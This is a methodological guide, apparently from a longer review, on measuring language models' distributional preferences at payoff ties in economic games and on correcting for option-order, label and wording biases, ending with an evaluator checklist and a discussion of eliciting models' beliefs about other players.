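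A switch in the model's choice when the sacrifice rises from 0 points to 1 is harder to interpret. The model may care about its partner only when helping requires no sacrifice. Or it may have picked (750, 400) out of habit, and stopped once the choice affected its own points. Repeating the tie with the options in a different order, and with the partner's payoffs swapped, would help distinguish these explanations.

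If the model chooses (400, 400) at the tie, the tester can run the ladder the other way and offer it extra points to accept the unequal option. A model that turns down (750, 425) gives up 25 points to stop its partner from getting ahead, which implies a weight below $-25/325$, or about −0.08.

Unlike the exact tie, the ladder assumes that the model values its own points. A model that ignored its score would give up any number of points and appear very generous. The tester can check for this by holding the partner's payoff at 400 and letting the model choose either 400 or 375 for itself. If it doesn't reliably take 400, the number of points at which it stops being generous is weak evidence of its concern for the partner, though its answers at the exact tie could still be informative.

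### One ladder for a partner who is ahead, another for one who is behind

People may care about a poorer partner but resent a richer one, and a single ladder can't measure both attitudes. The equality equivalence test, which Kerschbamer (2015) proposed in *The Geometry of Distributional Preferences and a Non-Parametric Identification Approach*, uses two lists. The chooser compares an equal allocation with unequal ones, which put the partner ahead in one list and behind in the other. Within each list, the chooser's own payoff in the unequal allocation rises in steps, and the tester records the payoff at which the chooser starts to prefer the unequal allocation.

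With the numbers used so far, both lists would offer (400, 400) against an alternative, which is (750, $y$) in the first list and (50, $y$) in the second. The chooser's own payoff, $y$, rises from below 400 to above it, so each list contains an exact tie at $y = 400$. In the first list, a chooser that likes helping a richer partner switches to the alternative before the tie, and one that resents the partner's lead switches after it. In the second, a chooser that cares about a poorer partner switches only after the tie, because it needs a higher payoff to accept leaving the partner with 50. If it switches at 425, its weight on that partner is $25/375$, or about 0.07.

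The two switching points separate four dispositions:

| Disposition | Weight on a partner who is ahead | Weight on a partner who is behind |
|---|---|---|
| Concern for both players | Positive | Positive |
| Dislike of gaps | Negative | Positive |
| Competitiveness | Negative | Negative |
| Self-interest | Zero | Zero |

Charness and Rabin classify motives by the same two weights. In their seven two-person games without a first move, 97 per cent of choices were consistent with concern for both players, compared with 75 per cent for a dislike of payoff gaps. A disposition that permits more choices will fit more of them, but concern for both players still did better when Charness and Rabin counted only choices where a disposition permits a single answer.

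The equality equivalence test assumes that the strength of the chooser's concern for the partner depends on whether the partner is ahead or behind, but not on how far. Krawczyk and Le Lec, in *How to elicit distributional preferences*, modified the test to check this assumption on people and found that it generally holds. It may not hold for a language model, so a tester could rerun the first list with the partner at 500 instead of 750 and see whether the estimated weight stays the same. Holzmeister and Kerschbamer (2019), in *oTree*, provide software for running the standard version with people.

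### Indifference and the inability to rank

A model may also split its answers evenly between (400, 400) and (750, 400). It might be indifferent to its partner's payoff, or it might value both equality and its partner's gain without being able to rank one above the other. Economists call the second case an incomplete preference.

The small-improvement test can separate the two. The tester slightly improves one option in a way the model should prefer, such as adding a point to the model's own payoff, and then does the same to the other option.

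| | Exact tie | (400, 401) or (750, 400) | (400, 400) or (750, 401) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | Splits | Takes (400, 401) | Takes (750, 401) |
| Unable to rank | Splits | Splits | Splits |
| Mildly prefers generosity | Takes (750, 400) | Takes (750, 400) | Takes (750, 401) |

An indifferent model should choose whichever option has the extra point, while a model that can't weigh equality against generosity should keep splitting its choices, because one point doesn't settle that conflict. The ladder step where the model gives up one point to be generous already supplies half of this test, since it has much the same effect as adding a point to the equal option.

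A split that survives the improvement does not prove that the model can't rank the options, because the improvement may have been too small to matter. Duffy and Smith (2024), in *The random thickness of indifference*, recount an example by the psychologist Duncan Luce, in which each cup of coffee in a long row has one more gram of sugar than the last. A drinker may be indifferent between any two neighbouring cups but have a clear preference between the first and the last. Indifference can therefore cover a range of small differences.

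Duffy and Smith's own experiment shows that human indifference is also partly random. They had 113 people choose between two lines, with higher pay for a longer line. In half of the trials, people could let a computerised coin toss decide. Each person faced every pair of lines five times under this rule. People chose the coin toss at least once in 518 of these sets of five, but all five times in only three.

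People seldom asked for the coin toss even when they couldn't see a difference. When the lines differed by one pixel out of 240, people who had to choose one picked the longer line 49.7 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. With the coin toss available, they used it in only about 19 per cent of trials. They knew that one line was always longer, which may have made them reluctant. A model may therefore be indifferent even if it seldom answers "either", and answering "either" three times in ten doesn't necessarily mean it is confused.

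A model can read the difference between 400 and 401 exactly, unlike a person comparing two nearly equal lines by eye, but it may still treat one point as negligible. Testing improvements of 1, 10 and 25 points would show whether larger differences change its choices. If the choices change at 10 points but not at 1, indifference to small improvements is a more natural explanation than an inability to rank the options.

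Experimenters can also test for indifference directly by letting people choose several options at once. In *Identifying Choice Correspondences*, Bouacida (2021) offered 214 people sets of small paid tasks, such as adding numbers or checking spelling. They could name as many tasks as they liked, and a random draw picked one of them. In some rounds, they earned a tiny bonus that grew with the number of tasks they named. People named more than one task in about 54 per cent of all choices.

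Without a bonus, an indifferent person has no reason to name a second option, so their choices may leave out some of their best options. A bonus gives them a reason, but it can also lead someone with a slight preference to include an option they like less. Bouacida therefore compares the rounds with and without a bonus. Where the choices in both rounds match, they identify the person's best options exactly. They matched in every set of tasks for 18 per cent of people, and the comparison narrowed down the best options for another 40 per cent.

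Bouacida also reviews experiments in which people had to pay to postpone a choice or hand it to a random device. Someone who is indifferent should refuse to pay, because either option would do. Willingness to pay therefore suggests indecision, but a refusal doesn't establish indifference, since a person with a clear favourite would also refuse.

A tester could combine both methods by adding an "either" option to Charness and Rabin's tie. An indifferent model should choose "either" when it earns an extra point and avoid it when it loses a point. A model that chooses it despite losing a point is more likely to be undecided, or to like random draws for their own sake, than to be indifferent. The tester's program should make the random draw, because Betley and colleagues found that models steer supposedly random picks towards what they like.

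### Ties inside ordinary games

In an ultimatum game over 100 points, a responder offered zero faces an exact tie, because it gets zero whether it accepts or rejects. A generous responder accepts, which gives the proposer all 100. A responder rejects if it wants equality, wants not to be behind, or wants to punish the proposer.

A responder gives up 10 points by rejecting an offer of 10 and 25 points by rejecting an offer of 25, so raising the offer tests how much the responder will give up to reject it. Unlike in the ladders above, the proposer chose the unfair split, so the responder may also want to punish that choice. Charness and Rabin removed that motive by having people choose between (800, 200) and (0, 0) without a first move, and nobody chose (0, 0). When the partner had first passed up (500, 500) or (750, 750), 9 and 12 per cent did, respectively.

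How the responder answers an offer of zero also determines which equilibrium the players reach. Suppose they divide $10 in whole cents, both want only money, and the responder accepts zero with probability $a$. A proposer who offers nothing earns $10a$ dollars on average, while one who offers a cent earns $9.99 for certain. The proposer therefore offers nothing if $a$ is above 0.999 and a cent if $a$ is below it.

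Mixed equilibria, in which players randomise, also contain ties. Every option that a player uses with positive probability must have the same expected payoff, because otherwise the player could gain by dropping a worse one.

In the standard stag hunt, stag and hare both yield the model an average of 2.67 points when its partner hunts stag with probability 2/3. The partner averages 3.67 points if the model hunts stag and only 0.67 if it hunts hare. A tester could create this tie by telling the model that its partner will follow a random draw with those odds. A generous model would then have reason to hunt stag. The two options still differ in risk, since stag yields 4 or 0 and hare yields 3 or 2, so a cautious model might hunt hare even if it cared about its partner.

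In matching pennies, if the partner tosses a fair coin, neither player's average payoff depends on what the model does, so concern for the partner gives the model no reason to prefer heads or tails. Any regular pattern in its choices must come from something else, such as a habit of picking heads without a reason to prefer it.

### Language models at ties and near them

Few studies have given language models an exact tie and reported the answers separately. Horton's 2023 rerun of Charness and Rabin's games on GPT-3 is now mainly of historical interest. Most recent evidence comes from scores that include a tied item and from choices that are close to a tie.

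In *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026) gave the six SVO items to eight models, including GPT-5.4, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5. They switched off reasoning and read the probability of each answer directly from the model. The models' average scores ranged from about 8 to 37 degrees. A perfectly selfish chooser that broke the tie at random would average about 0, so none of the models behaved like one.

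This doesn't show that the models gave the other person more in the tied item. They could have reached the same scores by giving up points in other items, or by favouring options in certain positions. In the original layout, a model that always took the first option would score about 30 degrees and count as prosocial, while one that always took the last would score about 15 and count as an individualist. Saponara and colleagues found that reversing the options tended to lower the scores, although GPT-5.4's rose. GPT-5.4 also moved from selfish to prosocial when the prompt asked it to predict a participant's choice instead of making its own. It would be more useful to report the tied item separately, with the probability of each of its nine answers.

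A tie can separate explanations that ordinary giving leaves open. In the dictator game, one player divides a sum of money and the other has no say. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, found that Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, gave away 46.4 per cent on average under a neutral prompt and still gave away 22.1 per cent when told to be selfish. Giving nearly half could come from concern for the other player, a wish for equality or a habit of dividing things in two. In Charness and Rabin's tie, the chooser gets 400 either way. Concern for the other player leads to (750, 400), while a wish for equality or a habit of even splits leads to (400, 400).

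Some evidence suggests models would lean towards the larger total. In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, Hosseini and Khanna (2025) had models and people allocate resources among several recipients. In one problem, the perfectly equal allocation was people's most common answer, at 32.6 per cent. GPT-4o gave it once in 100 attempts and the other models never did. The models still favoured other allocations when the researchers made those much more unequal. But these tasks are more complicated than a choice between two options, so a model may have overlooked the equal allocation rather than rejected it.

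*How Does AI Distribute the Pie?* (Araujo and Uhlig, 2026) asked six models for the lowest share they would accept in the ultimatum game, with between $10 and $10,000 at stake. The average minimum ranged from 0.23 per cent for GPT-5 mini to 46.7 per cent for Mistral 7B, a small older model. GPT-5 mini would therefore give up almost nothing to deny the proposer money, while Mistral would usually give up nearly half the total.

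The question does not directly test the tie, because a threshold of 1 per cent does not necessarily show whether a model would accept an offer of zero, when it gets nothing either way. The models could recognise this problem. Many wrote in their explanations that the smallest sensible offer depends on how the responder breaks a tie at zero, and recommended a tiny positive offer to avoid it. Asking the same models to accept or reject an offer of zero would show how they break the tie themselves.

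The thresholds were not very stable. The smaller Llama model usually rejected offers below half, but accepted small shares when it played on its own behalf against another AI. Gemma's average threshold was about 12 per cent in Araujo and Uhlig's experiment, whereas *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Gemma accepted any positive offer. The prompt or the version of the model may explain the difference. Either way, a single threshold is a weak basis for calling a model spiteful or forgiving.

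The clearest near-tie comes from a study of envy, *neuralFOMO* (Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues, 2025), in which eight models chose how many points to give themselves and a rival model. On one menu, the best options were 5 points for the model and 7 for the rival, or 4 for the model and 2 for the rival. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, both now old, always chose the second option, which gave them one point less and their rival five fewer.

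With the weights used earlier, a model prefers (2, 4) only if its weights on a rival who is ahead and on one who is behind add up to less than −0.5, which means a strong aversion to trailing or a strong wish to lead. For comparison, Charness and Rabin estimate that people put a weight close to zero on a partner who is ahead and a large positive weight on one who is behind.

The prompt may have produced much of this. It presented the task as an evaluation in which the model competed with a rival, and the model learned from later messages whether it was leading or lagging. Ramamoorthy and colleagues also describe the gap between the players as constant in this menu, but the rival leads by two points under (7, 5) and trails by two under (2, 4). A model that thought the evaluation was about ranking would have had good reason to choose (2, 4), even without any general dislike of others doing well.

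The models' explanations don't settle the matter. Claude praised (2, 4) as good for both sides and also for the lead it gave, although (7, 5) has twice the total. Ramamoorthy and colleagues call Mistral Small 3.2 consistently cooperative, yet report that it also reliably chose (2, 4). Replacing that option with (2, 5) would give the model exactly the same payoff as (7, 5), and removing the mention of rivals from the prompt in half of the runs would show how much of the apparent envy came from that wording.

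## Removing the effects of option order and labels

When payoffs are tied, even mild concern for the partner can decide a model's choice, but so can a habit of picking the first option listed, just as easily. This position bias matters most when the options are nearly equal, as they are in these tests.

Log-odds make it easier to see why option order affects a model's choices more when its preference is weak. An option's log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of its probability to the alternative's, so they are 0 at 50 per cent and about 2 at 88 per cent. Suppose that coming first adds 1.5 to an option's log-odds and coming second subtracts 1.5. If a model's preference for an option adds 6, the model will choose it 99.9 per cent of the time when it comes first and 98.9 per cent when it comes second. If the preference adds only 0.5, the figures are 88 and 27 per cent.

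*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports no position bias in any of eight models when the answer choices in questions from the American law school admission test were shuffled. The frontier models changed at most 6.2 per cent of their answers. But strong models nearly always find the right answers to these questions, so the results are a poor guide to what happens at a tie, where no option is better.

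### Offering the same thing twice

The simplest way to measure position bias is to offer a model two identical options. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Joy Buchanan and Joshua Foster had twelve models choose between investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and risk. In 170 of the choices, the two portfolios were identical, one labelled A and listed first, the other labelled B. The models had to answer with a single token, the unit in which they produce text, so they could not reason first.

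Buchanan and Foster score the answers with an index,

$$R = 1 - \frac{|P(A) - P(B)|}{P(A) + P(B)},$$

which is 1 when a model treats the two copies alike and 0 when it always picks the same label. An average index of $R$ means that the favoured label gets an average share of $1 - R/2$.

They also gave seven open-weight models pairs of different portfolios in both orders and counted how often a model picked the same position both times. This never happened in 1,260 comparisons where one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk. It happened 14 per cent of the time when the higher return came with higher risk, and 42 per cent of the time when the two portfolios were about equally good by the model's own estimated preferences. The last column of the table gives the results for these nearly equal pairs.

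| Model | Index for identical options | Share of the favoured label | Nearly equal pairs decided by position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.000 | 100% | |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.000 | 100% | |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.000 | 100% | 36% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.001 | >99.9% | 39% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.008 | 99.6% | |
| GPT-4o | 0.009 | 99.6% | |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.014 | 99.3% | 53% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.072 | 96.4% | |
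| Ministral 3 8B | 0.088 | 95.6% | 43% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.269 | 86.6% | 59% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.797 | 60.2% | 27% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 58.2% | 38% |

All twelve models favoured the clearly better portfolio whenever there was one, so misunderstanding the task doesn't explain the low scores. The figures of 14 and 42 per cent in the study's appendix contradict its main text, which plays down the bias on the grounds that it appears only when the portfolios are identical and the choice has no consequences.

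The index also poorly predicts which models' test results position will distort most. Llama 3.1 8B scores 0.836 and Gemma 4 scores 0.000, yet position decided about the same share of their nearly equal pairs. A given improvement in a portfolio moves Llama's log-odds about a fortieth as much as Gemma's. Llama's position bias is small in absolute terms, but its preferences are also weak, so the bias can still decide its choices.

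### The mirrored correction

Mirrored presentation shows the same options twice, swapping their positions and labels the second time. A bias toward the first slot makes the model pick that slot more often in both orders, while a preference for one option makes it pick the first slot more often in one order and less often in the other. A tester can therefore separate the two effects by comparing the orders.

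Call the options X and Y. Let $\ell_1$ be the log-odds of picking the first slot when X is there, and $\ell_2$ the log-odds of picking the first slot when Y is there. Then

$$\text{position effect} = \frac{\ell_1 + \ell_2}{2}, \qquad \text{preference for X} = \frac{\ell_1 - \ell_2}{2}.$$

If $\ell_1$ is 2.0 and $\ell_2$ is 1.0, the model picks the first slot 88 per cent of the time in one order and 73 per cent in the other. The position effect is 1.5 and the preference for X is 0.5, so the model would choose X 62 per cent of the time if position had no influence.

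With 100 runs in each order, the standard error of that 0.5 is about 0.19, so the 95 per cent interval runs from roughly 53 to 71 per cent. For open-weight models, the tester can avoid this sampling error by reading the probabilities of the two labels directly.

Two simpler methods give different answers from the same data:

| Method | Estimated preference for X |
|---|---|
| Average X's share over the two orders | 57.5% |
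| Pair up runs from the two orders and keep only pairs that agree | 73% |
| Halve the difference in log-odds | 62% |

Averaging over the two orders makes a preference look weaker, especially when the position effect is large. With a position effect of 5 and the same preference of 0.5, X's average share would be 50.3 per cent, which looks like indifference. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) reports a real case, in which models were shown two sentences and asked whether the first was more stereotypical than the second. Qwen3.5-9B answered yes almost every time, so it identified the stereotypical sentence in every pair where that sentence came first and in 0.5 per cent of pairs where it came second, for an average of 50 per cent. GPT-oss-20B scored 83 and 81 per cent in the two orders, so its high average can't be due to position.

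Keeping only the answers that agree has the opposite fault. In the example, it discards about two thirds of the pairs and doubles the log-odds of the preference. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) uses a version of this rule. A model compares two solutions in both orders, and if its verdicts disagree, the program picks a solution at random. That is sensible for finding the better solution, but a test of dispositions would lose many of the near-ties it was designed to study.

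The choice of method can greatly change a result. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) re-examined experiments in which models chose between human-written and model-written texts. Llama 3.1 70B favoured its own product descriptions 63 per cent of the time in the raw data, and 83 per cent once the analysis dropped items where the order of the options decided the choice.

Across 27 runs in that study, models picked the same position in both orders on between 8 and 84 per cent of items, with a median of 40. A model choosing at random would do so half the time. In 18 of the runs, however, models chose the model-written text significantly more or less often when it came first, which random choice would not produce.

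### When the correction fails

The mirrored correction still works when the position effect differs between pairs of options, because the tester calculates a separate effect for each pair. Measuring the bias once and subtracting it everywhere takes less computation, but is less accurate when the effect varies. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) describes one such method, PriDe, which estimates a model's leaning towards each label from a small sample of questions and removes it from the rest. Qwen 3 8B's average position effect, for example, was 0.30 towards the first slot in one of Buchanan and Foster's sets of portfolios and 0.97 towards the second slot in another. Using the first figure to correct the second set would have increased the distortion.

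The correction fails when the position effect depends on which option comes first. Suppose a model prefers a generous option to an equal one by 0.5 in log-odds. Coming first adds 2.0 to the log-odds of choosing the generous option, perhaps because its large number catches the model's attention early, but only 1.0 for the equal one. The log-odds of choosing the first option are then 2.5 when the generous option is first and 0.5 when the equal one is. The correction returns a preference of 1.0 instead of 0.5, which puts the probability of choosing the generous option at 73 per cent instead of 62.

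The two orders alone can't reveal this error, but identical-option controls may, if the tester pairs the generous option with a copy of itself and then does the same for the equal option. If the position effect is about 2.0 in the first control and about 1.0 in the second, the corrected preference is suspect.

If a model picks the first slot in every run of both orders, the log-odds are infinite and the tester learns only that position outweighs preference. The tester can solve this by reading the label probabilities, if the provider exposes them, or otherwise by running the price ladder from the payoff-tie tests in both orders. Suppose the model stops being generous when it must give up 30 points with the generous option first, but must gain 10 points to be generous with that option second. Assuming that position is worth the same number of points in both orders, generosity is worth 10 points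 (the midpoint of 30 and −10) and position is worth 20 (half the difference).

Games with more options need more orders. The three-option game with K, M and T has six. Rotating the list puts each option in each position with only three prompts, but M directly follows K in two of the three, so rotation doesn't remove any effect of which options are next to each other. Running all six orders takes only three more prompts and is worth doing. With seven options there are 5,040 orders, so only rotation or random sampling is practical.

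Mirroring also can't remove the effect of which options are offered. When Buchanan and Foster added a third portfolio that was clearly worse than the other two, the odds of choosing one of the original two over the other changed in every model, even after correction for position. A tester who adds an "either" option to a payoff tie, as suggested earlier, should therefore also run the tie without it.

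Correcting for position also doesn't remove the effects of wording. Buchanan and Foster repeated their experiment on the seven open-weight models with two other prompts that described the same portfolios. The index for identical options rose from 0.09 to 0.72 for Ministral with a more compact prompt, and fell from 0.80 to 0.17 for Gemma 2 with a prompt that used different synonyms. The compact prompt also reduced the position-corrected estimate of Llama 3.1 8B's risk aversion to about a sixtieth of its original value. It hardly changed the estimate for Gemma 4, which had one of the worst scores for identical options, so a model can have a severe position bias and still have a fairly stable preference.

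### Letters and words

In Buchanan and Foster's prompts, A always came first. Their "position effect" could therefore reflect a tendency to choose the first option, the letter A, or both. This doesn't affect their correction, because the portfolios swap both letters and positions.

Swapping the order of the options doesn't remove the effect of their labels if each option keeps its letter. Suppose J always stands for cooperation and F for selfishness. A model that tends to choose the letter J will look cooperative in both orders. The tester can correct for this by using both letter assignments in each order, which takes four prompts.

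Some models respond to letters more than to order. In the immediate answers that Foster collected for the matching-pennies study, Gemma 4 31B chose the first-listed letter 78 per cent of the time, Qwen3.8 27B 59 per cent and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 49.9 per cent. A tester who checked only the order would have passed Nemotron as unbiased, but it chose Z 24 percentage points more often than F, and W 24 points less often. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports a similar label effect in repeated games with options A and B. The excess probability stayed on A when the researchers reversed the order, but largely disappeared when the prompt included the model's stated beliefs about its opponent's strategy.

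Experimenters control for option order and labels with varying care. Affonso drew one of six neutral letter pairs at random for each trial and shuffled the order of the options in every round. This stops any one letter from favouring cooperation across the whole study, but a letter effect could still distort any single run. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) always presented the labels A and B, and the four payoff lines, in the same order, and acknowledges that it did not repeat its main experiments with these swapped.

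Hiding the labels has limited benefit. Jeong, Kim and Whangbo (2025), in *SCOPE*, tried hiding labels and shuffling options with Claude 3 Haiku, an old model, on a standard set of exam questions. Each change spread the model's answers more evenly over the four positions, and combining them worked best but did not remove the bias. The combination also reduced accuracy from 68 per cent to 24 per cent, about the level of guessing. Jeong and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had relied on shortcuts. It could equally mean that its answers no longer corresponded to the options as intended, in which case the more even spread would not show that the model was less biased. A tester who removes labels should confirm that the model can still pick out a clearly better option.

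When the options are meaningful words, models can favour one word whichever order the two appear in. In Crow Tech's *Arbitrary Choices Are Not Random*, Daniel Alonso (2026) asked 42 models to choose between two ordinary words, such as sweet and bitter, with nothing in the prompt to make either one correct. Each model saw each of the 30 pairs ten times in each order. The word originally listed first won 75.8 per cent of the time in that position and 59.3 per cent when listed second, an average of 67.5 per cent across the two orders.

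The models differed widely. LFM2-24B, from Liquid AI, picked the first word 82 per cent of the time and had almost no preference between the words themselves. GPT-5.4 picked the second word 65 per cent of the time. Gemini 3 Flash Preview had little preference for position but some of the strongest word preferences.

With both option orders counted equally, the models together chose sweet over bitter 91 per cent of the time, smooth over rough 88 per cent and quiet over loud 87 per cent. Word frequency in English explained only about 5 per cent of the variation between pairs. Triangle and oval were chosen exactly equally often, but this result pools all the models, so half of them could favour one shape and half the other.

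These word preferences persist when the options are reordered, so the mirrored correction would not remove them, but they are not preferences over outcomes. One sentence of context could reverse them. After a line about coffee served without milk, the share choosing "bitter" rose from 10 to nearly 100 per cent. A line about an almost empty bakery case, which Alonso had expected to favour "sweet", cut the share choosing "sweet" from 90 to 38 per cent. Each cell had only ten runs, so a result for one model on one pair is tentative, but the pooled shifts are far too large to be noise.

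A game whose options are called "share" and "keep" tests the model's response to those words as well as to the payoffs, and a game told as a story about hunters likewise tests its response to the story. Labeling the options with neutral letters avoids the first problem, and using several different stories, or none, guards against the second.

### What reasoning changes

*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the bias on exam questions by moving the correct answer through all four positions and comparing a model's accuracy in its best and worst positions. For the small Qwen3-1.7B, the gap was 15.3 percentage points when it answered directly and 5.1 when the prompt asked it to think step by step. For the larger Qwen3-235B, the gap fell from 12.1 points to 2.7. Models with built-in thinking modes showed almost no position bias. With step-by-step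 prompting, GPT-5.2's gap also varied by language, from 3.6 points in English to 20.8 in Chinese.

Results outside exams are less encouraging. *Tampered ML* (2026) asked models to choose between machine-learning research designs and versions with a planted flaw, and found that capable models often picked the original in one order but not in the other. Order also affected how long several of them reasoned and how confident they said they were.

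Buchanan and Foster asked four small models to explain their reasoning before choosing a portfolio, and the position effect grew in all four. For Llama 3.1 8B, it rose from 0.17 to 2.63. Reasoning also made the models respond more strongly to the portfolios, which offsets part of the increase, but the position effect still grew by a factor of 1.6 to 3.2 relative to their sensitivity to returns. For Qwen 3 8B, the position effect also changed direction.

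Mozo Quesada and colleagues found the same thing on questions about social stereotypes. When Qwen3.5-9B could think first, swapping two options changed between 40 and 67 per cent of its answers, depending on the category. With thinking switched off, swapping them changed 18 to 27 per cent. More than half of the replies with thinking reached the length limit, though nearly all of them still contained an answer.

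Part of the explanation may be that reasoning helps when there is a right answer to find. At a tie, a model can reason at length and still need some way to choose, as when GPT-oss models reasoned at length and then took the first item. This isn't the whole explanation, since the stereotype questions have official answers too. A tester can't assume that reasoning has removed the bias, so if the real test will use reasoning, the identical-option control should use it too.

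### Models told to choose at random

A lopsided result at a tie doesn't necessarily indicate a preference, because an indifferent model can't be assumed to split its choices evenly. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show this in *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models*. They gave seven models that handle both text and images 200 choices between equivalent options, told the models to choose at random, and repeated each choice 50 times with reasoning off.

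The study measured randomness with an entropy-based index, which is 1 for a perfectly even spread of answers and 0 when the model always gives the same answer. On the English text items, Kimi K2.5 scored 0.78 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.11. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered tails all 50 times when asked in English to simulate a coin toss, but mostly heads when asked in French. GPT-5.1 answered heads 84 per cent of the time in English and 54 per cent in Chinese. Replacing the letters A to D with shapes, Greek letters or random codes did not make the choices more even, and often made them less even.

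Claude chose "tails" 50 times out of 50, which nobody would take as a sign that it values tails. If tails had been the generous option in a payoff tie, the same choices would have looked like overwhelming evidence of generosity. A model's choices are meaningful evidence of generosity only if they follow the generous payoff when the tester moves it to the other option.

One of Zheng and colleagues' items showed four roses in a row, identical except for a blur on the third that people would hardly notice. Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the third rose 44 times out of 50 in English and every time in Chinese. The researchers attribute this to the blur, but a habit of picking the third item would produce the same result. Blurring a different rose would distinguish between the two explanations.

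Telling a model that the options are in random order doesn't remove its bias either, according to evidence reviewed in *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026). The paper also cites a comparison in which swapping the order gave more reliable judgments than extra repetitions of one order, for the same budget.

### A checklist for evaluators

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) follows much of the routine that a careful test needs: it presents every pair in both orders, with several rewordings and randomised labels. For tests at or near a payoff tie, an evaluator should do the following:

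- Pair each option with a copy of itself, using the same wording and reasoning setting as the real test.
- Run every order, or every rotation if the list is long, and include the order of the payoff lines.
- Use neutral labels from several sets, and give each label to each option equally often.
- Write several versions of the prompt, and report the corrected preference for each one as well as the average.
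- Include some choices where one option is clearly better, to confirm that the model reads the payoffs.
- Count refusals and unreadable answers separately for each order.
- For open-weight models, record which company served the model. Alonso found that the first-option rate of a single model varied by up to about 8 points between providers.

Refusals belong on the list because excluding them can distort the results. If a model refuses in 10 per cent of runs and chooses the generous option in 60 per cent of the rest, its generous share of all runs is 54 per cent, but could have been as high as 64 per cent had it always answered. The problem is worse if the model refuses more often in one option order than in the other. In Buchanan and Foster's study, Llama 3.1 70B put about a quarter of its probability on tokens other than A and B, which the analysis of its choices leaves out.

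The clearest reason to discard an item for a given model is that the model picks the same position in virtually every run of both orders, and the evaluator has neither probabilities nor a ladder to use instead. An item should also be discarded if the corrected preference changes direction between label sets or wordings by more than chance allows, or if the model fails to take a clearly better option in the same format. Controls with identical options reveal a further error, equal to half the difference between the position effects of the two options. If that error is as large as the corrected preference, the result is not evidence of a preference.

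An item with a corrected preference close to zero is still worth keeping. If the interval around that preference is narrow, the item shows that the model is close to indifferent between the options in that format.

The evaluator should fix these rules before looking at the choices, to avoid the temptation to drop items that spoil the pattern. Even when done honestly, discarding items will make the model look more opinionated than it is, because the items most likely to remain are those where its preference is strong enough to overcome the position effect. Reporting the results with and without the discarded items shows how much this matters.

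## Separating preferences from beliefs about the other player and from learned conventions

A model that keeps choosing an equal split after correction for order and labels may value equality, or it may have no interest in equality and choose the equal split because it expects its partner to do so.

In the three-option game, a match on K pays the row and column players 5 and 5, a match on M pays 4 and 9, and a match on T pays 7 and 3. Suppose a model in the row role names K. Write $q_K$ and $q_T$ for the probabilities it gives to its partner naming K and T, and $v_K$ and $v_T$ for how much it values those two matches, with a mismatch worth nothing. It prefers K to T when

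$$\frac{q_K}{q_T} > \frac{v_T}{v_K}.$$

For a selfish model, the right-hand side is 7/5, so it prefers K if it thinks K is more than 1.4 times as likely as T. A model that values the equal match twice as much as a match on T would prefer K even if it thought T was somewhat more likely. The two models would both name K in these cases, so the choice shows only that one ratio is larger than the other. To learn about a model's values, the tester has to measure its beliefs, hold them constant or make them irrelevant.

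Even this assumes that the model values the same things in every prompt. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* that if preferences can vary with whatever the model has just read, preferences alone can explain any behaviour. They therefore let preferences depend only on the action and the true state of the world. In a game, this means assuming, for example, that a model cares about equality to the same degree in every prompt.

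### Asking the model what it expects

It is better to ask the model how many of 100 partners would name each option than to ask for a single guess, because the choice between K and T depends on how much likelier one is than the other. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) describes a similar method for people playing a number-guessing game. Each participant spread 17 tokens, one for every other person in the session, over 20 ranges of numbers. The researchers then checked whether the participant's own number was a best response to that forecast.

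Suppose a model in the row role expects 20% of partners to name K, 30% to name M and 50% to name T. On that forecast, it would average 1 point from naming K, 1.2 from M and 3.5 from T. If it names K, selfishness doesn't explain the choice, but a preference for equality, habit or a careless forecast might. If it had expected 80% of partners to name K, we would learn little from its choice of K, because a selfish model would also name K. Researchers can make the same comparison in the stag hunt, using the two-thirds threshold.

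Asking a model to predict the other player's move can change its own choice, as it did for GPT-4 in the Battle of the Sexes. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025), GPT-4.1 agents took on more complementary roles in a group guessing game when they had individual personas and were told to think about what the others might do. Yamin and colleagues avoid this problem by asking for the probability and the action in separate conversations.

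Two answers from separate conversations might have nothing to do with each other, so Yamin and colleagues propose two tests of whether a stated belief could really be guiding a model's choices:

- Among cases where the model states the same probability, its choice should not help to predict what is actually true. If it does, the model has information that it left out of its stated belief.
- As the stated probability of an outcome rises, the model should move towards the actions that are worth more if that outcome occurs.

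Both tests are necessary, because a model that stated random numbers and acted at random would pass the first. When Yamin and colleagues applied their tests to simulated medical diagnosis, the models' choices contained information about the patient that their stated probabilities lacked, although the discrepancy was small for the strongest models. In self-play, a model could also fail the first test because both copies favour the first option in the same prompts. Each copy's choice would then help to predict the other's, whatever either of them believes.

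The game must also be one where beliefs about the other player matter. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) reports that a model facing a random opponent identified it correctly only 26 per cent of the time, yet made the best move with probability 0.87. Constant defection is a good reply to a random opponent and a safe one when the opponent is unknown. Against tit-for-tat, a program that copies the other player's last move, the model learned to cooperate in the games where it identified the program. Coordination games test beliefs better than the prisoner's dilemma because the best option depends on what the partner does.

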